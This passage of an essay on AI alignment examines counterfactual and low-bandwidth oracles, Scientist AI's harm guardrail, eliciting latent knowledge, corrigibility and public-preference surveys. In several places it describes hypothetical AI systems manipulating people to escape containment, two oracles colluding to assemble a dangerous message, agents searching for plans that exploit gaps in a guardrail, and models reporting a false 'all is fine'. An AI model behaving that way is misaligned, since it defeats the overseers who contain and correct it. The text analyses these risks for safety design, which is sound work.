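All of this assumes that publishing a forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts. Suppose savers will keep their money in a bank if a respected oracle puts the bank's chance of failing below 50%, but will otherwise all withdraw it and cause the bank to fail. Then either forecast, that the bank will fail or that it will survive, comes true if the oracle publishes it.

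| Published forecast | What happens | −(F − o)² | 2oF − o², with F = 1 for failure | 2oF − o², with F = 1 for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will fail | It fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bank will survive | It survives | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The common rule gives both forecasts a perfect score, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. The rule 2oF − o² scores one higher than the other, because the forecast now affects F² and the two rules are no longer equivalent. Under this second rule, the oracle would ruin or save the bank depending on a programmer's arbitrary choice to write 1 for failure or for survival.

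Some questions have no accurate answer. Suppose regulators will rescue the bank if the oracle forecasts a 50% or higher chance of failure, and the bank will fail if they don't. The oracle's best forecast is then about 50%, which is badly wrong whether the bank survives or fails.

Warnings have a similar problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle gives a 90% chance of a flood and the town builds a wall in time to prevent it, the forecast scores −0.81. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score higher if its warning were too dull to persuade anyone to build the wall.

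### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead people to release it. The design works as follows:

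1. Somebody asks about F, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until it can measure F, then scores the answer and pays the reward.

The reward is therefore

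R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The oracle maximises R by answering with the expected value of F given an erasure, in other words what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast. It gains nothing from an answer that tricks people into releasing it, because it has already shut down with a reward of 0 in every case where people can read what it wrote.

If the bank has a 3% chance of failing when no forecast is published, the oracle answers 3%, even though a published forecast of 100% would also have come true. The designers have replaced a choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts with a question that has one right answer, and they didn't have to tell the oracle whether anyone wants the bank to survive.

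Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 without publicity, the network would predict 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true on publication, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but training doesn't reward the oracle for giving it. The experiment shows that the formula rewards accurate predictions of what happens when nobody reads the forecast, as intended. It doesn't test whether the design would contain a clever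 oracle, because this network had no way to manipulate anyone.

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause harm through its answers, but it also has no incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of failing if no forecast is published. The oracle truthfully reports 60%, savers read the forecast and panic, and the bank certainly fails. Whoever decides whether to publish the forecast therefore has to consider the harm to savers.

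The design also limits people to questions whose answers an automated system can score, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the answer. Otherwise the oracle learns nothing about the treatment. Each erasure also deprives them of an answer they wanted. In the variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers, but the design then depends entirely on that model.

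People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. In the bank example, the first oracle might predict a panic that the second oracle's answer would cause.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts which answers the oracle can give. The designers write a list of permitted answers, which at the extreme contains only "yes" and "no". If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can instead permit any shorter message. The oracle may still have escape as a goal, but the list doesn't include the answer that would get it released.

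Suppose the list contains the names of companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is presumably the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. The reward has to depend on this one answer only. An oracle that cared about its later rewards could give a series of answers that were harmless individually and dangerous in combination.

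Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers are confident that any of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe, but an answer to their question takes 10 bits (1,024 possibilities). They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't check the first half until they have both, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message. Designers therefore need questions whose answers they can check one piece at a time.

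A short list of possible answers protects people from an elaborate trick, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Choosing between "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" takes only one bit, and either forecast could bring about its own outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. The weather is a good subject for such questions, but a small company's share price is a poor one because investors may bid it up when the oracle names the company.

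The designers have to decide which answers are safe. In the formal model, an answer is dangerous if it leads to the oracle's escape, and whether it does is mostly a question of fact about computers and people. If the designers also want to exclude answers that ruin banks or help poisoners, they have to decide which effects count as harm.

Human preferences can also enter through the reward. Suppose a funder asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be subjective. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would have to predict what the funder will like, so it would be learning some of the funder's values. Subjective rewards make the low-bandwidth oracle useful for a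 much wider range of questions, but for those questions the design depends on human values.

### Relevant, understandable and not manipulative

Most people want an explanation or a plan from an oracle, not just a number or a name, and a huge number of true statements could go into either. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that a powerful AI could work like Google Maps. It would generate information and display it in a convenient form, and people would decide what to do with it. He called this "tool AI".

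Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* identifies four "magical" components in such a system, a term of art for components whose workings nobody has yet specified. The system has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explain its plan to the user. Because the search can't be exhaustive, the plan it finds depends on which plans the algorithm can easily generate, as well as on the user's question.

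The explanation is hard to specify. If you ask a chess program why you should move a pawn, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold into the right shape. So the designers might require the oracle's plans to be understandable and reward it for how accurate the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences are, but the oracle would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user's mind.

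Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that there isn't one, and that the patient will die soon and unavoidably. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the forecast was correct. The system selects this answer because it is technically correct and cheap, and, as the commenter explained in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, it gives no weight to the suicide.

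Rewarding something other than accuracy doesn't obviously help. An oracle rewarded for good outcomes may tell the patient something false because it leads to a better outcome. An oracle rewarded for the patient's happiness may persuade the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky argues that an instruction like "just make suggestions" sounds much safer in English than when someone tries to write it as a program, though he doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain.

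The example is a strong argument against choosing answers for their effect on the user, but an oracle doesn't have to work that way. Google Maps shows distances and driving times in a fixed format, whatever the driver will do after seeing them, and a designer could fix the format of an oracle's reports too. The format still reflects human preferences, because somebody decided that drivers care about minutes and not about the number of lampposts on the route. Making that choice for a road map takes very little knowledge of what people care about, but nobody could say in advance which of the millions of consequences of a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals belong in the report.

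The user can supply some of the missing information by asking follow-up questions. A woman considering a new drug can ask whether it will affect her heart or her sleep, and the oracle can answer without information about which matters more to her. But she can't ask about a risk she has never imagined. If the drug will make her unable to recognise her children's faces, she needs the oracle to mention it unprompted, which requires at least a rough model of what people would want to hear about.

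Manipulation is a further problem, since a speaker can mislead people by carefully selecting true facts. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite *Thinking inside the box* for a list of ways an oracle might gain more control, including blackmail, bribery and pretending to be benevolent. Some of these methods involve lying, but others, such as blackmail, can work through truthful threats.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requiring accuracy limits a language model's ability to promote conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The models could substantially shift beliefs in either direction. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative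 and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI, so designers can't rely on user satisfaction to detect a manipulative oracle. When the experimenters told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

This is encouraging for people who want to specify an oracle without values, because requiring accuracy alone produced most of the effect. However, such a rule works unusually well against conspiracy theories, which are hard to support using only true statements. On a question like whether to build a dam, an oracle could argue very effectively for either side without saying anything false. Deciding which selection of true statements is fair requires some view of what the listener would want to know.

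### Honest reporting as a narrower target

Designers could give up on relevance and ask only that the oracle report honestly what it has worked out. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". A model may contain information about the world that its answers don't reveal, and the challenge is to make its answers reflect that information.

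Suppose a model controls a dam, and people check the water level on a gauge that has jammed. The model can infer from the rainfall that the reservoir is about to overflow, so its report is honest only if it gives the water level as high. Designers can specify this kind of honesty without knowing how bad a flood would be or which moral theory is right. They only need the report to match the model's own estimate of the water level. In principle, this is much narrower than specifying what makes an answer helpful or good.

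The difficulty is in training a model to report its own estimate of the facts, because people can reward correct answers only where they know the answers themselves. Suppose a model answers questions about the water level in a reservoir, which people check with a gauge. While the gauge works, a model that reports its own estimate of the level gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the gauge, so training on those cases can't distinguish the two. If the gauge jams and the reservoir is about to overflow, the first model will report the danger and the second will report that everything is fine.

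The missing information is about how the model works and how its internal concepts correspond to ours, not about human preferences. Nobody has a complete solution to this problem, but its difficulty isn't evidence that oracles need values. Even with a solution, the user would still have to work out what is relevant and think to ask about the reservoir. If she instead asks "Is anything going badly?", the model needs information about what she would count as bad before it can answer honestly.

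### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is currently the proposal closest to a pure predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented the Scientist AI design that same year. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument that the design's central component, the Predictor, is safe.

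The Predictor takes a statement and any context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and then learns to please the people who rate its answers. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model could pick up human goals from the first stage and a habit of steering people from the second, so they change both the data and the training signal.

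A preparatory step sorts every record in the data into facts and "communication acts". Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data includes only the fact that the website made the claim. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor estimates the probability of a flat Earth from how well it would explain all the records together.

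The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and updating on all the data according to the rules of probability. The training objective is zero only if all the Predictor's answers match this target. Bengio and colleagues also require the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers after release. The counterfactual oracle achieves something similar by hiding its answer while waiting for real events, whereas the Predictor learns from a fixed collection of past records, which its answers can't affect.

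This description of prediction contains almost no human values. The statement "torture is wrong" enters the data as something somebody said, and Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the Predictor will converge on the moral truth. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle without having the goal of upholding it. LawZero writes that its method produces "neither sycophant nor schemer" but doesn't produce a saint.

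The design handles the bank by asking the Predictor what would happen if the system released each possible forecast. A forecast q of some event is consistent if

q = Q(event | the system releases q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. "Certain to fail" and "certain to survive" both satisfy this. A separate program around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it can prefer the forecast that makes a harmful event less likely. If the designers have listed bank failures as harmful, the Scaffold publishes "certain to survive". If no forecast is consistent, it looks for one that comes close. Human preferences therefore do what accuracy couldn't, and they do it in a part of the system where people can see them.

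The Predictor also partly addresses the problem of latent knowledge. It can give a probability directly or average over explanations that another component, the Explainer, generates in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement in an explanation, and training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. Training should therefore penalise a plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could encode beliefs that it never puts into words. A Predictor's explanation could also be too long or too technical for anyone to follow, like the chess program's tree of moves.

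Their paper contains no experiments, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models already have some of the consistency that the Predictor's training is meant to produce. For example, suppose a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and a claim it reports has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. The claim should then have a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being true. If a model gives the first three numbers but, in a separate conversation, gives the claim an 85% chance of being true, its answers are inconsistent.

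Potash asked each of seven models 1,590 questions of this general kind. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. The check is useful here because it doesn't require knowing the right answer or any human preference. But it falls far short of a test of honesty, because a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong or deceptive, and the questions were small puzzles whose answers had no effect on anything.

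### Where the harm threshold gets its content

Scientist AI uses the Predictor as a guardrail to limit the effects of its answers on the world. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If the first probability is sufficiently higher than the second, the system returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause a harmful event, so the user gets no answer.

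Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so

increase = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

and the system withholds any answer whose increase reaches a threshold α. Suppose α is 1:

| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
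| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 40% | 60% | 0.81 | Release |

With this threshold, the guardrail blocks an answer that adds 0.2 percentage points to a small risk and releases one that adds 20 points to a large risk. Designers may have good reasons to be stricter about risks that are otherwise rare, but they are judging which risks matter as soon as they choose log-odds instead of ordinary probabilities.

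H is the most important human contribution. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H "a normative decision" and say people should make it. Their examples for H include an AI that escapes human oversight, one that concentrates resources in one actor's hands, and severe psychological harm to a chatbot's users. People also set α and a separate limit on the total risk from a series of answers, and they set the rule for choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts.

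*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says developers can write a policy in ordinary language rather than define harm mathematically. A guardrail then estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the policy. If it is unclear whether "don't injure patients" covers heavy sedation, the guardrail also considers the reading that forbids it. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), treats harm as a variable in the model of the world. Either somebody supplies a function that gives the probability of harm in each state, or the system observes harm, so that past cases in the data affect its forecasts. In both versions the system can learn what causes harm without being told, but the specification of what counts as harm has to come from people or their records.

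The definition of H even plays a small role in training. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to be about whether releasing an answer would cause H. This affects which questions the Predictor learns to answer accurately, though it doesn't change the correct probabilities. If the designers forget a kind of harm, the guardrail won't check for it, and the Predictor may also be worse at predicting it.

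The guardrail also treats silence as the cautious choice. But if a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, withholding the answer could kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries a risk need a separate analysis. The low-impact agent that does nothing on a motorway poses the same problem, and in both cases designers have to know something about what people stand to lose.

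The safety theorem in the 2026 paper starts once people have chosen H and the limit on total risk. It says that

probability of training a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of H above the limit. If the possible untrained Predictors are grouped by their distance from the target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require a long series of coordinated errors. If harming 100 users took 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and each error independently had a 1% probability, the probability of making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this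 figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent.

The theorem is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small. The theorem covers only misaligned Predictors, not errors caused by a lack of data or people who misuse correct answers. If a single true forecast would start a bank run, only the guardrail could prevent it, and only if somebody had included bank runs in H.

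Bengio and colleagues say they don't know how to choose H correctly, and that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is good enough because the Predictor has no incentive to look for gaps in it. That seems reasonable for a system that only answers people's questions. It is less convincing when the Predictor vets the plans of an AI agent that has goals, which is another use they propose. Such an agent might search through thousands of plans for one that the guardrail accepts, and if H has a gap, some of the plans that pass will exploit it.

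## Whether people with different values agree about restricted systems

Armstrong's hope for simplified preferences depends on the factual claim that people agree far more about restricted systems than about morality. His example in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* is that an agent should avoid breaking vases and ignore convection currents. He expects people of all views, and a wide variety of "plausible imaginary agents", to accept that advice, but he cites no survey or experiment.

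### Calling an agent low-impact and wanting one

The example is plausible because a lot of moral disagreement is about whether a change is good or bad, rather than whether it is important. Suppose half the residents of a town want a statue of a general removed and the other half want it kept. If a robot pulled the statue down while repainting a nearby bench, nearly everyone on both sides would say it had done something important. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure ignores whether a change is a gain or a loss, so designers could protect the statue without working out which side is right.

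People can agree that an agent is low-impact without agreeing that it is good, though. Under Armstrong's impatient value system, any delay is intolerable while people are suffering. A man whose daughter will die within a month might hold something like it. If an unrestricted AI could probably cure her by commandeering a few laboratories, he would agree that the restricted agent has a low impact and object to it for that reason. Anyone who thinks the present state of the world is a catastrophe could make the same objection.

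His complaint doesn't refute Armstrong. To specify low impact, designers need the father to tell them which effects are large, and he can do that even if he hates the design. But if he knows that his answers will determine what the agent may do, he has a good reason to lie and call the seizure of a laboratory a small effect. So designers can't completely separate what people count as low-impact from what those people want.

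### Disagreement about what matters at all

The statue is an easy case because both camps care about it. If a robot clears out a barn and destroys a nest of forty mice, a farmer may see the mice as part of the mess, while a neighbour who cares about animals may think their deaths were the most important thing the robot did. They would disagree about whether the robot's impact was low as well as whether they liked the result.

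The designers could include the neighbour's values in the reference set, so that the robot leaves the nest alone and the farmer loses a little convenience. But another neighbour may care just as much about insects, and a robot that has to spare every insect can't mow a lawn or drive a tractor across a field. The designers then have to decide whose concerns can stop the robot, which is the kind of moral decision they were hoping to avoid.

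Even the convection currents example is less simple than it looks. During an outbreak of an airborne disease, the movement of air in a room helps determine who gets infected, so people with different values would all care about it. They would still agree with each other, but not with the advice as Armstrong wrote it. They share a judgement about ordinary rooms and an understanding of when a room stops being ordinary.

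### True answers and permitted questions

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement, which is helpful when considering an oracle. Two people who disagree about whether the cinema is open have a descriptive disagreement, and one of them is wrong. If one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel, they have a preference disagreement, and neither is wrong. If they disagree about whether they are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, they have a moral disagreement, which Robinson treats as a dispute about what is true.

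People who disagree about the death penalty can still agree on what would make an answer to "Does it reduce the murder rate?" correct, even if they expect different answers. This kind of agreement holds across nearly all value systems, so an oracle can settle the question without taking a moral side.

People agree much less about which questions an oracle should answer. Most would want it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. They would disagree about whether it should tell a woman how to get an abortion where it is illegal, or tell a couple which of their embryos is likely to be born deaf. Both questions have true answers, and the dispute is about what happens once somebody has them. Robinson says that even an oracle's advice can affect people in morally significant ways, and adds in a footnote that it wouldn't be useful if it couldn't.

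### Agreement without shared reasons

Armstrong needs the kind of agreement that the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral theories support the same principles, each for their own reasons. In a passage Robinson quotes, the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies this idea to AI. He suggests that if there is a global overlapping consensus on human rights, designers could align AI with those rights without imposing one group's values on another.

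Robinson objects that this approach works only where people agree. People might all accept, for example, that an AI should judge actions by their consequences, but disagree about which version of consequentialism it should use. She therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step, after which designers need another method for whatever is still in dispute.

A restricted system may need less of that second method. Robinson considers an AI that has to make decisions for people, including how a self-driving car should handle an unavoidable crash. When people disagree about whether a side effect matters, a low-impact agent can often avoid causing it, or ask. It loses some usefulness each time, and in a few situations, like the one on the motorway, doing nothing is disastrous.

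In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and on a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he quotes John Stuart Mill's earlier version of this idea, that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree about secondary ends.

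In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein also describes the reverse, where people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it covers. "Avoid important side effects" is such a phrase. The farmer and his neighbour can both accept it and still disagree about the mice, so their agreement is of almost no use to a designer. Agreement about particular cases, such as the vases, is more useful because each case could serve as a training example.

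The trouble with agreement on cases is that the reasons behind it can come apart in a new case. Suppose one person would spare vases because they belong to somebody, another because people would be upset to lose them, and a third because they are beautiful:

| Vase | Ownership | Feelings | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lovely one on a family's mantelpiece | Spare it | Spare it | Spare it |
| A lovely one in a wreck that nobody owns or will ever find | May break it | May break it | Spare it |
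| An ugly one whose owner would never miss it | Spare it | May break it | May break it |

An agent that learned only from examples involving mantelpieces would have no way to tell which reason to follow in the wreck. Courts have the same problem, but they can hear arguments about a new case before deciding it. An agent that acts quickly or in unfamiliar places may have to act before anyone can discuss the case.

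### Whether aliens would agree

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* raises the possibility of much wider agreement. The problem is to build an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as incomplete and possibly containing mistakes they will want to correct. Making the agent uncertain about its goals isn't enough, because it may average over the possible goals and go ahead with whichever action comes out best. If the designers tell it that the right goal depends on what the programmers want, it may take the programmers apart, learn everything about them down to the molecules, and then act on what it learned.

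Yudkowsky suggests that the attitude designers want in a corrigible AI might have a fairly simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Aliens building a corrigible AI would then want the same core, and so would an AI building another AI. Aliens who care only about the arrangement of certain crystals would have no opinion about vases, but if they had built a powerful AI that might contain mistakes, they too would want to be able to fix it. They would agree with human designers because they were in the same situation, so the agreement wouldn't require shared values.

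Armstrong denies this. He writes that, in his experience, "there is no such thing as a generally low-impact or corrigible agent", and that designers have to specify some of what humans in particular would count as corrigible.

They may be talking about different parts of the problem. According to Arbital, people want a corrigible agent, among other things, to ask before taking large or high-impact actions. The crystal aliens would want that too, but they would want their agent to ask before it moved a crystal, and they might not mind if it destroyed a city. What counts as manipulating a programmer presumably also depends on how the programmer's mind works. So humans and aliens could agree on an outline and still need quite different details. An agent could perhaps learn those details from whoever built it, which would leave the designers less to write down.

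The Arbital article advises caution about relying on the idea, because it would be hard to test whether an AI that seemed corrigible while less intelligent than people would stay corrigible as it became more capable. The article recommends also keeping specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the central principle as a second line of defence.

### What people want from chatbots

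Several groups have asked large numbers of people how AI systems should behave. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Before talking to any models, the participants used a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to rate how important various qualities were in a language model. The average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The average for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Those ratings roughly followed a bell curve, so about two-thirds of them fell between 28 and 80.

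People from very different places agree that answers should be factual, which is encouraging for oracles. But they may still disagree about which answers are factual, and the importance they gave each quality was only weakly related to how they later rated real conversations. Refusing to answer also lowered a model's ratings, so people don't seem to regard it as a neutral default.

Participants then chose the best of up to four models' answers to their own questions. In the US sample, even the most popular model would win only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But a low-impact agent doesn't have to be anybody's favourite, and people with different preferences can still agree about which outcomes are harmful.

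Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each rule by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. The two groups largely agreed on most of the 275 rules that remained after moderation. The median score was 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

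Multiplying the shares protects a large group from being outvoted, but it does little for a small minority. If 3% of each group objected to a rule because it ignored insects, and everyone else agreed with it, the rule would still score 0.94. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Armstrong's claim is about people of all persuasions, so the 3% matter more to it than their small effect on the score suggests.

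Two surveys drew on a single pool of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This doesn't measure how often people agreed with each other, since two people who each match the model on 80% of comparisons between two answers could match each other on as few as 60%. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings.

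*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own, which produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Many of these conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the full set of criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of comparisons. The prompts were chosen to be contentious, so people probably agree more than this about ordinary requests.

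One of these prompts bears closely on what an oracle should answer. A manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants opposed complying with the request, even if the advice described employment law accurately and stayed within it.

### Evidence about restraint

Some results from OpenAI's survey are more relevant to low impact. People agreed strongly with the parts of the Model Spec on expressing uncertainty and on "avoid overstepping", and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. This fits Armstrong's picture quite well, since people accepted restraint in general but disagreed about morally loaded topics. However, they were judging text, where overstepping means something like adding an unrequested paragraph, which is very different from a physical side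 effect such as breaking a vase.

One result from Huang and colleagues points the other way. A rule modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics had enough support to enter the public's constitution. It favours responses that neither injure people nor let them come to harm through inaction. An agent that followed the part about inaction would not be low-impact, because people are coming to harm all the time and it would have to intervene. The father with the dying daughter could quote this rule to support his case. However, participants may have supported it simply because they recognised a famous line, and nobody asked them to weigh it against a rule about not intervening.

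Huang and colleagues also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but it left out one of the few proposals about what an AI should do in the world without being asked.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses of AI agents across nine areas of life. Each person judged one use per area, so about 58 people judged each use. How much they wanted to automate varied a lot across areas, but in their written answers, many were happy for the AI to do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved, kept watch or had the final say. This suggests some agreement about corrigibility, at least among Americans who already use AI, but provides little evidence about side effects.

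None of these five studies measured which side effects of an agent's work people consider large enough to count. Researchers could test Armstrong's claim fairly cheaply by recruiting people whose values clash, such as vegans and cattle farmers, and describing the same robot and list of side effects to everyone. Each person would say how significant each effect was, whether it was good or bad, and whether they would want the robot switched on. If Armstrong is right, the groups will agree far more about significance than about the other two questions. The list should include cases where people may disagree about significance, such as vases in shipwrecks and mice in barns, because agreement on easy cases, such as vases on mantelpieces, would fit almost any theory.

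## How much preference information is needed

Suppose somebody ran that survey, and the vegans and the cattle farmers agreed about which side effects are significant. Would designers then have less to learn? In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong infers that they would, because one low-impact rule could serve many different moralities. Whether that follows depends on what we count. There are at least three candidates:

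- Description: the length of the shortest statement of the rule that the system could apply, in bits (one bit settles one yes-or-no choice).
- Questions: how many questions people have to answer before the system knows the rule well enough to use it.
- Effort: the work it takes to make the system act on the rule once the system has it.

A short rule can still require a lot of information about people's preferences. An agent told to "do only what Maria would approve of" may have to ask Maria thousands of questions to follow it.

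### A short rule from long values

Suppose a value system consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether insects matter and whether a promise to a dead person is binding. It takes 1,000 bits to state. If the rule for a low-impact agent depends on only 50 of these facts, designers need 50 bits to pick it out. The same rule follows from 2⁹⁵⁰ different value systems, so somebody who knows the rule still can't tell which of them is right. This much of Armstrong's argument is sound, because the rule leaves out information that a full value learner would need.

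But 50 is an invented number, and we can't infer the real number from agreement. People might differ on only 10 of the 1,000 facts and share the other 990. If the rule depends on all 990, everyone will agree about it, but the designers will have saved only 1% of the work. Agreement within a group shows only that the rule doesn't depend on facts that vary within it. So it matters a lot whether Armstrong is right that "plausible imaginary agents" would accept the rule too. If aliens who care about crystals accept it, it can't depend on much that is peculiar to humans.

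The calculation also depends on an unstated assumption that there is a simple way to get from the 50 facts to the rule. The rule has to give a verdict on every side effect the agent could cause. Suppose there are a million kinds. If the verdicts follow from the 50 facts by a short procedure, such as "leave alone anything these facts mark as precious", describing the rule takes 50 bits plus the procedure. If the verdicts follow no pattern, the designers may have to list all million, which takes a thousand times as many bits as the value system itself. The same 2⁹⁵⁰ value systems would still lead to that rule, so value systems can agree completely on a rule that is harder to describe than the values behind it.

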